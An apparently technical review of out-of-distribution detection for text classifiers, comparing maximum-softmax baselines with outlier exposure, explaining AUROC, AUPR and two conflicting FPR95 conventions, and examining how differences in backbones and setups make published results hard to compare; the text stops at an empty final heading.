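# Out-of-distribution detection in text classifiers: why maximum-softmax baselines and outlier-exposure methods are hard to compare

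## Detecting unfamiliar text: the task, the scores and the metrics

Out-of-distribution detection is the problem of recognising inputs that differ from the data a machine-learning model learned from. Text classifiers need it because an ordinary classifier assigns every text to one of a fixed list of classes, even when none of them fits. For example, a bank's chatbot might sort requests into transfers, balances, lost cards and past transactions. If a customer asks to open a joint account, none of these classes is right, but the classifier still returns one of them, and the customer may be shown a transfer form.

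Data from the same source and classes as the training set are in-distribution (ID). Data from another source, or from classes absent in training, are out-of-distribution (OOD). This definition of OOD is loose, and Arora, Huang and He (2021) complained in *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* that the field had little consensus on a formal one. They described two types of OOD text: texts from unseen classes (semantic shift), and texts with a new topic or style to which the old labels still apply.

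Some requests that match no class are much harder to spot than others. Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021), in *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, compared a request for a banking service that the system does not support with a request to a banking system for an online TV show. The classifiers they tested had far more trouble with the unsupported banking request. A catch-all class does not obviously solve this. *Banking Done Right* (2025) prints the instructions for a digital bank's intent classifier, which has six categories, including one for casual or off-topic messages. A question about football belongs in that category, but a request to freeze a card is neither off-topic nor a clear match for any of the other five.

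Two approaches are common in the literature on text. The first scores each input by the classifier's own confidence, usually its maximum softmax probability (MSP), which Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. This requires no change to the trained classifier. The second is outlier exposure, introduced by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, which also trains the classifier to give near-uniform probabilities on a separate collection of outlier texts. The detector can then still use MSP as its score.

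### From logits to a score

A neural text classifier works in two stages. A backbone, such as the pretrained language model BERT, turns the text into a list of numbers (768 of them in the models that Zhang and colleagues used). A final layer then turns that list into one raw score per class. These raw scores are the logits, and they can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts the logits z into probabilities p, and MSP is the largest of them:

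pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

MSP = maxᵢ pᵢ

Suppose the joint-account request produces logits of 2, 1, 0.5 and −1 for transfers, balances, lost cards and past transactions. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72, 1.65 and 0.37, which add up to 12.12. Dividing each by that sum gives probabilities of 0.61, 0.22, 0.14 and 0.03. The classifier predicts "transfers", with an MSP of 0.61.

The softmax probabilities include no option for "none of these". The four probabilities must sum to one, so the largest is always at least a quarter, or at least a half when there are two classes, as in most sentiment classifiers. Softmax also ignores the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 5 from all four makes every class score far lower but does not change the probabilities. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, a 2026 study of plant-disease images, describes the classes as being in zero-sum competition, which can inflate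 confidence on OOD inputs.

The exponential is a further problem because it lets small changes in the logits shift the probabilities a great deal, as Hendrycks and Gimpel pointed out. If the top logit in the example rises from 2 to 4, MSP jumps from 0.61 to 0.92. Their classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average MSP of 0.91. Their part-of-speech tagger, trained on the Wall Street Journal, gave words from weblogs an average MSP of 0.93.

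Hendrycks and Gimpel found that MSP tends to be lower on OOD inputs than on ID ones. A detector needs only that difference, so MSP is useful even though a value of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance that the answer is right. The detector compares MSP with a threshold and flags any input that scores below it. With a threshold of 0.7, the chatbot would pass the joint-account request to a member of staff.

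The method fails when an unsupported request looks enough like a supported one. In one test, Zhang and colleagues took a customer's request for a better credit score, an intent their classifier had no class for. They masked the words that this intent shared most often with a supported one, but the classifier still chose "credit limit change" with a confidence of 0.86, so any threshold below that would have accepted the request.

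### AUROC and AUPR

A detector's performance depends on the threshold applied to its scores, so most papers report at least one number that summarizes performance across all thresholds. This is usually AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen OOD text gets a higher OOD score (here, a lower MSP) than a randomly chosen ID text. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50%, and perfect separation gives 100%.

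In an invented test set, 19 of the 20 ID texts have an MSP of 0.9 and one has 0.3, while 18 of the 20 OOD texts have an MSP of 0.4 and two have 0.99. The OOD text has the lower MSP only when an OOD text at 0.4 is paired with an ID text at 0.9, which accounts for 18 × 19 = 342 of the 400 ID–OOD pairs. AUROC is therefore 342/400, or 85.5%.

AUPR, the area under the precision-recall curve, depends on how common OOD texts are in the test set. Recall is the share of positive examples that the detector flags, and precision is the share of flagged examples that are positive. A detector that guesses at random has a precision equal to the share of positives in the test set, so that share is the chance level for AUPR. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich tested with one OOD example to every five ID examples and counted OOD as positive, so their chance level was one in six, about 16.7%. The chance level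 in the invented test set is 50%.

AUPR depends heavily on the ratio of ID to OOD texts and on which class is treated as positive. In the invented example, AUPR is 90.3% when computed step by step as average precision with OOD as the positive class. If there are five times as many ID texts with scores in the same proportions, 95 at 0.9 and five at 0.3, AUPR drops to 72.1%, although the detector is unchanged and AUROC stays at 85.5%. With ID as the positive class, AUPR for the same 120 texts is 97.2%.

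An AUPR is nearly impossible to interpret without its base rate and positive class, so Hendrycks and Gimpel printed the chance level beside each one. When they trained a classifier on six Reuters news subjects and tested it on two others, AUPR was 100% with ID as the positive class and 56% with OOD as the positive class. The 56% is the more impressive figure because chance was 4.5% for OOD and 95% for ID.

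A low base rate also matters in practice, but AUROC does not reflect it. If 20 of a chatbot's 1,000 daily messages are unsupported, a false-alarm rate of 5% flags 49 supported requests, more than twice the number of unsupported ones. Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015) argue more generally in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot* that ROC plots can mislead readers when positives are rare.

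### Two quantities called FPR95

Many papers also report FPR95, the false positive rate at the threshold that gives a 95% true positive rate. Its meaning depends on whether in-distribution or out-of-distribution text is the positive class, which varies between papers.

If OOD is the positive class, the threshold must catch 95% of OOD texts, and the false positive rate is the share of ID texts it also flags. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich used this metric in 2018, though they set detection at 90% for text classifiers. Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Pretrained Transformers Improve Out-of-Distribution Robustness*, called the 95% version FAR95, for false alarm rate, and so did Arora and colleagues.

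If ID is the positive class, FPR95 is the share of OOD texts that the detector wrongly accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID texts. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (Liang, Li and Srikant, 2017) defined FPR95 this way for images, and *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (Uppaal, Hu and Li, 2023) did so for text.

Lower is better for both metrics, but they can give very different results for the same detector. In the invented test set, 95% detection means catching 19 of the 20 OOD texts. Only 18 of them score 0.4, so the threshold must be high enough to flag a text that scores 0.99. That threshold also flags all 20 ID texts, so the false-alarm rate is 100%. For 95% acceptance, the detector must accept 19 of the ID texts, which it can do by accepting every text that scores 0.9 or above. The only OOD texts it then accepts are the two at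 0.99, so it misses 10% of the outliers.

The table sets this detector, A, beside a second invented one, B, for which the two figures trade places while AUROC stays the same.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| MSP of the 20 ID texts | 19 at 0.9, one at 0.3 | 18 at 0.8, two at 0.2 |
| MSP of the 20 OOD texts | 18 at 0.4, two at 0.99 | 19 at 0.3, one at 0.9 |
| AUROC | 85.5% | 85.5% |
| False alarms at 95% detection | 100% | 10% |
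| Missed outliers at 95% acceptance | 10% | 100% |

If one paper reported A's missed outliers and another reported B's false alarms, both would print "FPR95: 10%". *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) found this mismatch between published benchmarks, as well as papers that never state which class is positive. The survey *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) defines FPR95 as the share of OOD samples mistaken for ID, but then links it to a model's "propensity for false alarms", a term that usually means the opposite error.

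Both figures depend heavily on a few extreme scores. If one of detector A's two OOD texts scored 0.4 instead of 0.99, its false alarms would fall from 100% to 5%, while its AUROC would rise only from 85.5% to about 90%. Real results show milder versions of this. When Hendrycks, Liu and colleagues used MSP with sentiment classifiers, which of two classifiers was the better detector depended on the metric. The one built on RoBERTa, a relative of BERT with more pretraining data, had a slightly better average AUROC than the one built on the base version of BERT (88.7% against 88.1%) but clearly more false alarms at 95% detection (43% against 33%).

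Guessing scores 95% on either version of FPR95. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested several confidence scores on a classifier trained on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other. With the threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution text, the scores missed more than 95% of outliers from SNLI and more than 92% from QNLI, two other sentence-pair datasets, so they were about as good as guessing. However, SNLI is a debatable test because it has the same three labels as MNLI, and a confident answer there may be correct.

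The two conventions also differ in whether a developer could use them in practice. Anyone with ID data can find the threshold that accepts 95% of it. The threshold that catches 95% of OOD texts changes with the OOD test set, and a bank does not have the OOD texts in advance. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues objected to this practice of setting a new threshold for each OOD dataset. With one threshold that accepted 95% of ID images, a detector based on MSP missed 4% of outliers from one image collection and 51% from another, although its AUROC on the harder collection was still 90%.

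### Unfamiliar texts and ordinary mistakes

A classifier can also be wrong about texts that do belong to its classes. If a customer reports a lost card and the chatbot opens her list of past transactions, it has misclassified an in-distribution request. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting such errors as a separate task from OOD detection, even though they used MSP for both. Papers on the two tasks also share metric names. In *Average of Pruning* (2023), for example, the negatives for AUROC and FPR95 are OOD data in OOD detection and misclassified ID examples in error detection.

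A score that detects a classifier's errors well does not necessarily detect OOD texts well. Hendrycks and Gimpel trained a classifier on 15 of the 20 topics in a collection of newsgroup posts. MSP separated the classifier's right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 89%, but separated the 15 known topics from the five held-out ones with an AUROC of only 75%. On a Reuters dataset with 40 known subjects and 12 held-out ones, MSP did better on OOD texts (95%) than on errors (91%).

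Li and colleagues argue that the confusion is about concepts as well as terms. A low MSP indicates that no label has a high probability, which is different from the input coming from outside the training distribution. A message that mentions both a transfer and a balance may get a low MSP even though it is ordinary. A classifier of cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with high confidence if the aeroplane has the features that distinguish cats from dogs.

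A classifier's ordinary mistakes therefore affect OOD results. *Out-of-Distribution Detection & Applications With Ablated Learned Temperature Energy* (2024) reports that, for image classifiers, every detector tested was much better at telling OOD examples from correctly classified ID examples than from misclassified ones. A study that leaves misclassified texts out of its ID test set should then get better figures than one that includes them. The standard metrics also penalise a detector for flagging an ID text that the classifier misclassifies, although a bank would want a person to see that message too. *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (2026) calls for evaluating the two kinds of failure together, which published metrics rarely do.

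Besides their metrics, two studies of MSP and outlier exposure can differ in the backbone, the stopping rule for training, the OOD test texts, the split of a dataset into known and unknown classes, the random seed, and the data available to each method before testing.

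## The first comparison on text: maximum softmax probability and outlier exposure, 2017–2018

Hendrycks and Gimpel reported the earliest MSP results on text in their baseline paper, posted in 2016 and published in 2017. At the end of 2018, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich tested outlier exposure against MSP on three text datasets. The two papers used different classifiers and OOD texts, so their MSP figures are hard to compare.

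### The baseline results of 2017

Hendrycks and Gimpel used small models, with a different one for each kind of task. They trained a sentiment classifier on 25,000 IMDB film reviews. It averaged 50-dimensional word vectors over each review and applied a linear layer, so it ignored word order. The newsgroup classifier was also linear, with 30-dimensional word vectors. For Reuters news stories, they used one-layer networks whose input recorded only which words a story contained.

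The most elaborate model was a tagger, which labels each word with its part of speech. It was a three-layer long short-term memory network (LSTM) that read each sentence in both directions. An LSTM reads a sentence word by word and keeps a running summary of it.

| ID data | OOD test data | Classifier | Training | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB film reviews | Product reviews | Linear, averaged word vectors | 15 epochs, early stopping | 95% |
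| IMDB film reviews | Snippets by professional film critics | Linear, averaged word vectors | 15 epochs, early stopping | 94% |
| 15 newsgroups | 5 other newsgroups | Linear, word vectors | 20 epochs | 75% |
| 6 Reuters subjects | 2 other subjects | One-layer network | 5 epochs | 92% |
| 40 Reuters subjects | 12 other subjects | One-layer network | 5 epochs | 95% |
| Newswire, tagged word by word | Tweets | Three-layer LSTM | 10 epochs | 80% |
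| Newswire, tagged word by word | Weblogs | Three-layer LSTM | 10 epochs | 61% |

MSP did very well on IMDB. The sentiment classifier gave reviews from outside the dataset an average MSP of 0.62 or 0.63, close to the minimum of 0.5. However, a camera review is still positive or negative, so a detector that flags it may reject a text that the classifier would have labelled correctly.

The newsgroup and Reuters tests are closer to the bank chatbot's problem, because texts on the held-out subjects have no correct label. MSP did much worse on the newsgroups than on Reuters, but the experiments used different texts, numbers of classes and classifiers, so they don't explain the gap.

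Hendrycks and Gimpel attribute the 61% on weblogs to style, since weblogs are closer to newswire than tweets are. It probably also matters that the tagger scores single words. Every word of a weblog counts as OOD, including "the" and "of", which are just as easy to tag in a weblog as in a newspaper.

In their general account of the method, Hendrycks and Gimpel count only correctly classified ID examples as positives, but in the passages on images and on IMDB they use all the ID test examples. The choice affects the results because misclassified texts tend to have lower MSPs. The IMDB classifier got 11.9% of its test reviews wrong and gave those an average MSP of 0.74. Suppose that a correctly classified review has a higher MSP than an OOD review 95% of the time, and that a misclassified one does so 75% of the time. AUROC is then 95% if only correctly classified reviews count, but 0.881 ×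 95% + 0.119 × 75% = 92.6% if all of them do. Two research groups could therefore both follow the paper and report AUROCs more than two points apart for the same detector.

The chance levels for IMDB are also hard to reconcile with the stated test set sizes. According to the text, the OOD test sets held 500 product reviews and 1,000 critics' snippets. Against 25,000 IMDB reviews, these would make up about 2% and 4% of the test data, yet the printed chance levels are 11% and 28%, which would require roughly 3,100 and 9,700 OOD texts. The discrepancy doesn't affect AUROC, but the paper also reports AUPRs of 60% and 80% with OOD as the positive class, and researchers can't match the test conditions for those figures without knowing how many OOD texts were used.

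Hendrycks and Gimpel advised later researchers to use a variety of datasets and architectures and to compare any new method with MSP scores from the same classifiers, rather than treat the original numbers as fixed targets. This kept the field from being tied to models that would soon be outdated. It also gave every paper its own baseline, so a method's gain over MSP depends partly on how well MSP did in that paper.

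### The outlier-exposure objective

Outlier exposure adds a second term to the loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce. For a classifier with K classes, the full loss is:

loss = average over ID texts of [−log p_y(x)] + λ × average over outliers of [−(1/K) Σₖ log pₖ(x′)]

The first term is the usual classification loss for a training text x with correct class y, and it is small when the classifier gives y a high probability. The second term applies to an auxiliary outlier x′, which has no correct class. It averages the negative log probabilities of all K classes, which is the cross-entropy between the uniform distribution and the prediction. It reaches its minimum, log K, when the classifier gives every class a probability of 1/K. The outlier term is weighted by λ, and setting λ = 0 leaves only ordinary training.

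*Reducing Network Agnostophobia* (Dhamija, Günther and Boult, 2018) proposed the same outlier term for images in the same year as Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, and proved that equal class probabilities minimise it. Dhamija and colleagues trained classifiers of handwritten digits with letters as outliers, then tested them on characters from the Devanagari script. *Breaking Down Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and colleagues, 2022) credits the loss to a 2018 paper by Lee and colleagues. The main contribution of the outlier-exposure paper was to use large, varied collections of real data as outliers, and to test whether the benefit carried over to outliers from other sources.

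A single training step shows how the outlier term works. Suppose a classifier with three classes gives an outlier the probabilities 0.9, 0.05 and 0.05. The outlier term is −(ln 0.9 + ln 0.05 + ln 0.05)/3, or about 2.03, compared with a minimum of ln 3, or about 1.10. To reduce it, training needs the gradient, which is the rate at which the loss changes as each logit changes. Written in terms of the logits, the outlier term is ln Σⱼ exp(zⱼ) − (1/K) Σⱼ zⱼ, and its derivative with respect to the logit zᵢ is:

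pᵢ − 1/K

The gradient in the example is therefore the prediction minus one third, or about (0.57, −0.28, −0.28). Training moves against the gradient, so it lowers the first logit and raises the other two. If the logits moved by exactly these amounts, the probabilities would become 0.794, 0.103 and 0.103, and the outlier term would fall to about 1.59. In practice, training changes the logits by adjusting the network's weights, so the size of the step depends on the learning rate and the other texts in the batch. The gradient shrinks to zero as the prediction approaches one third for every class.

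If an ID text has the same prediction and its correct label is the first class, the classification term gives it a gradient of (−0.10, 0.05, 0.05). With λ = 1, the confidently classified outlier's gradient on the first logit is more than five times as large in magnitude. This may help explain why a short period of exposure can have a large effect on a classifier that has already learned its task.

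The entries of the outlier gradient sum to zero, so the term evens out the logits without directly lowering their overall level. Dhamija and colleagues found that known and unknown inputs still overlapped in the magnitude of their backbone features. They therefore proposed a second loss that also shrinks the features of outliers and enlarges those of known inputs.

The uniform target can also affect predictions on ID texts, because the same weights process both ID texts and outliers. *AOE* (2026) proves that uniform targets shrink the differences between the predictions for ID classes. Temperature scaling, which divides the logits by a constant before the softmax, shrinks these differences less under the theorem's conditions when the best finite temperature is used. The classification term counteracts the uniform target by encouraging confident predictions on ID texts, and λ sets the balance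 between the two.

### What the trained score measures

Bitterwolf and colleagues worked out what an ideal classifier would predict if it minimised the outlier-exposure loss with unlimited data. Let q be the probability that a text comes from the ID source and not from the auxiliary outliers. Let m be the probability of its most likely class, assuming that it does come from the ID source. The classifier's MSP would then be:

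MSP = q × m + (1 − q)/K

MSP after outlier exposure therefore depends both on how foreign a text is and on how hard it is to classify. Suppose the bank's four-class chatbot gets a message that mentions both a transfer and a balance. The message is almost certainly ID (q = 0.99) but ambiguous (m = 0.5), so its ideal MSP is about 0.50. A request to open a joint account may be more likely foreign than not (q = 0.4), but it clearly fits "transfers" better than the other classes (m = 0.97). Its ideal MSP is about 0.54, so the detector would flag the ordinary message before the unsupported request.

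A detector can avoid this problem by estimating q directly. Bitterwolf and colleagues tried this on images by training a classifier with an extra output that only separated ID images from auxiliary outliers. It detected OOD images about as well as outlier exposure did. When they trained several outlier-based methods in exactly the same way, all performed similarly. This suggests that, for images at least, having the outliers matters more than using the uniform target. Later text detectors use outliers in other ways, and *AP-OOD* (Hofmann, Huber and colleagues, 2026) proposes one that can work with a limited supply of them.

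Another option is to keep the outlier-exposure classifier but replace MSP with the cross-entropy to the uniform distribution, which training reduces on outliers. This score uses the probabilities of all the classes, while MSP uses only the largest. Predictions of (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.39, 0.01) have the same MSP, but their cross-entropies to uniform are 1.24 and 2.02. The first is closer to uniform, so a detector using cross-entropy would rank it as more likely to be out-of-distribution.

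Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich found that this score improved detection in their image experiments, but they did not report it for text. Hendrycks and Gimpel had earlier tried a related measure of distance from uniform on classifiers trained without outliers, and its results were close to those of MSP. With two classes, MSP and cross-entropy to uniform rank texts identically because the larger probability determines the smaller one, so the choice between them does not affect detection.

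### The text experiment of 2018

Hendrycks and colleagues tested outlier exposure on three text classifiers. The first sorted posts from the 20 Newsgroups dataset by topic, the second sorted questions from the TREC dataset by the kind of answer they ask for, and the third labelled sentences from film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST) as positive or negative.

All three used a gated recurrent unit (GRU) as their backbone. Like an LSTM, a GRU reads one word at a time and updates a running summary. *Source code for pytorch_ood.model.gru*, from the OOD detection library pytorch-ood, contains a copy of the model. The model represents each word by 50 numbers and has two GRU layers. Its final summary of a text is a list of 128 numbers, which a linear layer converts into logits.

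Each classifier trained for five epochs, or passes through the ID training data, and its MSP scores then served as the baseline. Outlier exposure added two epochs of training on the combined loss, with λ = 1 and sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as outliers. The score was again MSP.

The OOD test texts came from ten other sources, including image captions from Multi30K and sentences from the WMT16 translation data. The figures below are averages over the ten sources and ten runs.

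| ID dataset | AUROC of MSP | AUROC of MSP after outlier exposure | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 82.7% | 97.7% | 15.0 |
| TREC | 82.1% | 99.3% | 17.2 |
| SST | 61.6% | 89.3% | 27.7 |

The share of ID–OOD pairs that the detector put in the wrong order fell sharply, from 17.3% to 2.3% on 20 Newsgroups, from 17.9% to 0.7% on TREC, and from 38.4% to 10.7% on SST.

SST had the largest gain but also by far the weakest baseline, an AUROC of 61.6%, which is not much better than guessing. In the earlier paper, MSP had reached 94–95% with another film-review sentiment classifier, a linear model trained on IMDB. That classifier learned from full-length reviews, while the SST classifier learned from single sentences, and the two were tested on different OOD texts. Outlier exposure could have added at most five or six points to the IMDB results. The 27.7-point gain on SST therefore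 reflects MSP's poor performance with this GRU as much as it reflects the effect of outlier exposure.

The formula from Bitterwolf and colleagues suggests one reason SST also had the lowest AUROC after exposure. With two classes, a sentence that is equally likely to be positive or negative has an ideal MSP of 0.5, whether or not it is ID. A lukewarm or factual sentence from a film review would then have the same MSP as an outlier. Newsgroup posts, with 20 possible topics, are less likely to be so evenly balanced. This explanation is tentative because the formula describes an ideal classifier, and a small GRU may be far from one.

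The published SST figures are also inconsistent. The main table gives a mean AUROC of 89.3% after outlier exposure, while the appendix gives 90.07%. The appendix also lists results for each of the ten test sources. These average 89.27%, which matches the main table, so the appendix's mean appears to be wrong. It may have come from a separate experiment that used Project Gutenberg books instead of WikiText-2 as outliers, where the reported AUROC was 90.1%, but the paper does not state the cause.

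### The case for the method

Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich's main argument for outlier exposure is that it works on outliers not seen in training. In *outlier exposure*, the notes to their published code (2019), they say that the classifier learns heuristics that generalise to new distributions.

They contrast this with ODIN, a method for images that Liang, Li and Srikant proposed in 2017. According to the notes, ODIN needs a separate model for each OOD dataset, and examples from that dataset for tuning. A bank has no such examples in advance, but with outlier exposure it could train one classifier on outliers it chose itself and use it for every kind of OOD input. The 2018 experiment likewise used one setting for all ten test sources.

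The Project Gutenberg result partly supports this argument. Books and encyclopaedia articles are quite different kinds of text, but AUROC on SST changed by less than a point when one replaced the other as the outlier set. The method does not seem to depend on one particular set of outliers, at least for this dataset.

However, a test source can be new to the classifier and still be easy to detect. All ten sources were collections separate from the ID dataset, whereas the earlier paper's newsgroup test used held-out topics from the ID dataset itself. A classifier could learn to recognise that a text is not a newsgroup post without getting any better at detecting newsgroup posts on new topics.

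### Controls the experiment lacked

The baseline classifiers trained for five epochs and the outlier-exposure classifiers for seven. The paper has no control that trained for two more epochs without outliers, which would have meant running the same code with λ = 0. More training on ID texts can change a classifier's confidence and so raise or lower the AUROC of MSP. Two more epochs are unlikely to explain gains of 15 to 28 points, but the experiment cannot separate their effect from that of the outliers.

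It is also unclear how two epochs and λ = 1 were chosen for text. Researchers usually choose such settings on validation data kept separate from the training and test data. For OOD detection, this requires validation outliers, which the paper describes only for images. The claim that the test sources stayed unseen would be easier to assess for text if the paper described the texts used to choose the settings.

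Hendrycks and colleagues found that detection on text improved significantly when they processed the outliers to look more like the ID texts. Without this step, a network can use superficial cues to tell the two apart. pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.dataset.txt.newsgroups* describes its copy of the newsgroup dataset as stemmed (words are cut back to their roots), and the file names contain "no-short", which suggests that short words were removed too. Ordinary Wikipedia sentences contain many short words, such as "of" and "in". If the newsgroup posts had none, a network could reduce the outlier term just by looking for short words, and would learn little that helps with other outliers.

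The preprocessing is therefore part of the method. A later study that used the same loss and λ but left WikiText-2 unprocessed might find a much smaller gain and conclude that outlier exposure works badly.

Unknown words could be another superficial cue. In pytorch-ood's *Newsgroups 20*, a later benchmark built around the same GRU, the vocabulary contains only words from the newsgroup training posts, and all other words share one token. Texts from almost any outside source will contain that token more often than newsgroup posts do. A network exposed to Wikipedia during training could learn to give near-uniform predictions whenever the token is frequent, which would work just as well on image captions. If the 2018 classifiers handled unknown words similarly, part of their success on ten sources may come from this cue. Held-out newsgroups would be a stricter test because their posts share more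 of the vocabulary.

Averaging over ten runs makes the figures more reliable, but the tables do not show how much the runs differed. This omission hardly matters for a gain of 15 points or more, but the 0.8-point difference between WikiText-2 and Project Gutenberg could easily be chance.

The text experiment also applied outlier exposure only by fine-tuning a classifier that had already learned its task. Hendrycks and colleagues compared fine-tuning with training from scratch, where outliers are included from the first epoch, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images in ten classes. Training from scratch gave better detection and fewer classification errors but took more time. The published text results may therefore understate what outlier exposure can do. Training from scratch would also have made a fairer comparison easy, because both classifiers could have trained for the same number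 of epochs.

Improving detection can make classification worse. In Li and colleagues' 2025 experiments on CIFAR-10, outlier exposure improved the detection of most kinds of unseen classes, though not of handwritten digits. It also lowered accuracy by more than 10% on images that belonged to the known classes but looked different from the training images. Similarly, a sentiment classifier trained to be unsure about anything that is not a film review might make more mistakes on product reviews. Detection scores alone would not reveal those mistakes, and AUROC could even rise if the product reviews counted as OOD.

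MSP was the only baseline in the comparison that used no outliers, and it may have been a weak one. The pytorch-ood benchmark trained a GRU on 20 Newsgroups for ten epochs without outliers and tested several scores on three out-of-distribution datasets. MSP had an average AUROC of 80.5%, compared with 87.9% for the largest logit before the softmax and 88.4% for the energy score, which is based on the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. The latter two scores keep the overall level of the logits, which the softmax discards. Changing the score thus raised AUROC by almost eight points with no further training, about half the gain from outlier exposure on the same dataset in 2018. The two gains are only roughly comparable, because pytorch-ood used a single seed and a different set of test sources. Liu and colleagues also did not propose energy for OOD detection until 2020, so it was not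 an established alternative in 2018.

Hendrycks and Gimpel's newsgroup classifier was linear. The GRU code comes from the outlier-exposure project, although the benchmark's page attributes the GRU to the baseline paper. "The MSP baseline on 20 Newsgroups" can therefore mean a linear model tested on five held-out topics, with an AUROC of 75%, or a GRU tested on ten outside sources, with an AUROC of 82.7%. According to pytorch-ood, the GRU experiment can no longer be rerun exactly because the dictionaries that mapped words to numbers are not available.

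## Changing the backbone: from word vectors to pretrained transformers

Outlier exposure raised the AUROC of small recurrent networks by 15 to 28 points in the 2018 experiment. Two years later, Hendrycks and colleagues obtained a gain of similar size on sentiment data without outlier training, by replacing the backbone and keeping MSP as the score.

### MSP with eleven backbones

The 2020 study trained 11 sentiment classifiers on SST-2, the two-class version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. The OOD texts, none of which were used in training, came from 20 Newsgroups, the image captions in Multi30K, the translation data in WMT16, and two collections of sentence pairs, RTE and SNLI.

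The simplest classifier was a bag-of-words model, which ignores word order. Six others started from word2vec or GloVe vectors, which are learned from large bodies of text and represent a word the same way wherever it appears. They either averaged the vectors or passed them through an LSTM or a convolutional network (ConvNet), which detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring words. Only the word vectors were pretrained, and the rest of the network was trained on SST-2 alone.

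The other four were pretrained transformers: BERT in two sizes, a compressed version of BERT called DistilBERT, and the large version of RoBERTa. A transformer computes a vector for each word that depends on the words around it. Pretraining trains the whole network, mainly by having it predict hidden words. Fine-tuning on SST-2 then adapts the network to sentiment.

| Backbone | Accuracy on SST-2 | Mean AUROC of MSP | False alarms at 95% detection |
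|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 80.6% | 54.2% | 88.4% |
| Average of word2vec vectors | 81.4% | 51.8% | 86.2% |
| Average of GloVe vectors | 80.3% | 64.5% | 76.9% |
| LSTM with word2vec | 87.5% | 49.3% | 92.2% |
| LSTM with GloVe | 87.4% | 60.4% | 85.4% |
| ConvNet with word2vec | 85.3% | 69.5% | 66.9% |
| ConvNet with GloVe | 84.8% | 72.5% | 63.1% |
| BERT Base | 91.9% | 88.1% | 33.0% |
| BERT Large | 93.6% | 88.4% | 30.5% |
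| RoBERTa | 95.6% | 88.7% | 43.0% |

DistilBERT had a mean AUROC of 83.1%, so compressing BERT cost about five points but left it well ahead of the best ConvNet.

An average AUROC near 50% can hide scores far above and far below chance. The bag-of-words classifier had an AUROC of 77% on Multi30K captions but only 17% on newsgroup posts. When a newsgroup post was paired with an SST-2 film review, the classifier was more confident about the newsgroup post roughly five times out of six. Length may be part of the reason, because newsgroup posts are much longer than SST-2 sentences and contain more words whose contributions can add up to a large logit.

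RoBERTa raised far more false alarms than BERT Large despite its slightly higher mean AUROC, and most of the extra ones came from Multi30K and WMT16. On the Multi30K captions, RoBERTa's AUROC was two points lower (89% against 91%), yet its false-alarm rate was 61% against BERT's 23%. RoBERTa must have made very confident sentiment predictions on a small group of captions, which pushed the threshold high enough to flag most of the film reviews. On newsgroup posts, RoBERTa was better by both metrics, so a study that tested only on those would have reached the opposite conclusion from one that tested only on captions.

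### Outlier exposure or a better backbone?

Three of the five OOD sources also appear in the 2018 experiment by Hendrycks and colleagues, which used a GRU trained on SST. The table compares the AUROCs on those three.

| OOD test data | GRU, MSP | GRU, MSP after outlier exposure | BERT Base, MSP | RoBERTa, MSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 75.7% | 86.8% | 92% | 92% |
| Multi30K | 58.5% | 88.3% | 93% | 89% |
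| WMT16 | 60.2% | 92.9% | 85% | 83% |
| Mean | 64.8% | 89.3% | 90.0% | 88.0% |

On average, a GRU with outlier exposure did about as well as a pretrained transformer without it, but the two differed more on individual sources. BERT was better on SNLI and the captions, while the GRU was about eight points better on WMT16. The Wikipedia sentences used as outliers may resemble WMT16 text more than they resemble image captions, although neither paper tested this.

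The comparison is only suggestive, because much more than the backbone changed between the two papers. The 2018 paper lists 8,544 training and 2,210 test reviews for SST. Those sizes match the full treebank, which includes neutral sentences that SST-2 omits, and the paper does not mention removing them. If they stayed in the test set, many ID texts had no clear sentiment and may have received low MSPs, which would have lowered the GRU's AUROC.

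The SNLI texts also differed between the papers. In 2018 each text was a single sentence, the hypothesis from an SNLI sentence pair, but in 2020 each text joined a premise to its hypothesis. The GRU figures are averages over ten runs, while the 2020 paper does not report how many runs its figures represent. The GRUs trained for five epochs, plus two with outliers, whereas the transformers followed the standard BERT fine-tuning procedure with some light tuning.

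Such details mattered for the 2020 study's own recurrent networks. On the same three sources, the LSTM averaged 63.0% with GloVe, close to the GRU's 64.8%, but only 55.3% with word2vec. Changing the word vectors moved the average by almost eight points, far more than the 0.7 points between BERT Base and the exposed GRU.

Even if the figures were fully comparable, they would leave one combination untested:

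| Backbone | Ordinary training | With outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| GRU | 64.8% | 89.3% |
| BERT Base | 90.0% | Not tested in either paper |

The gains from outlier exposure and pretraining, each about 25 points, can't add up in full because BERT Base is only ten points short of a perfect AUROC. Outlier exposure cut the GRU's share of wrongly ordered ID–OOD pairs from 35.2% to 10.7%, a factor of about 3.3. The same factor would raise BERT Base's AUROC from 90% to about 97%. But the gain could be close to zero, because pretraining may already let a classifier detect most of the outliers that exposure helps a GRU detect.

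### Transformers trained with uniform targets

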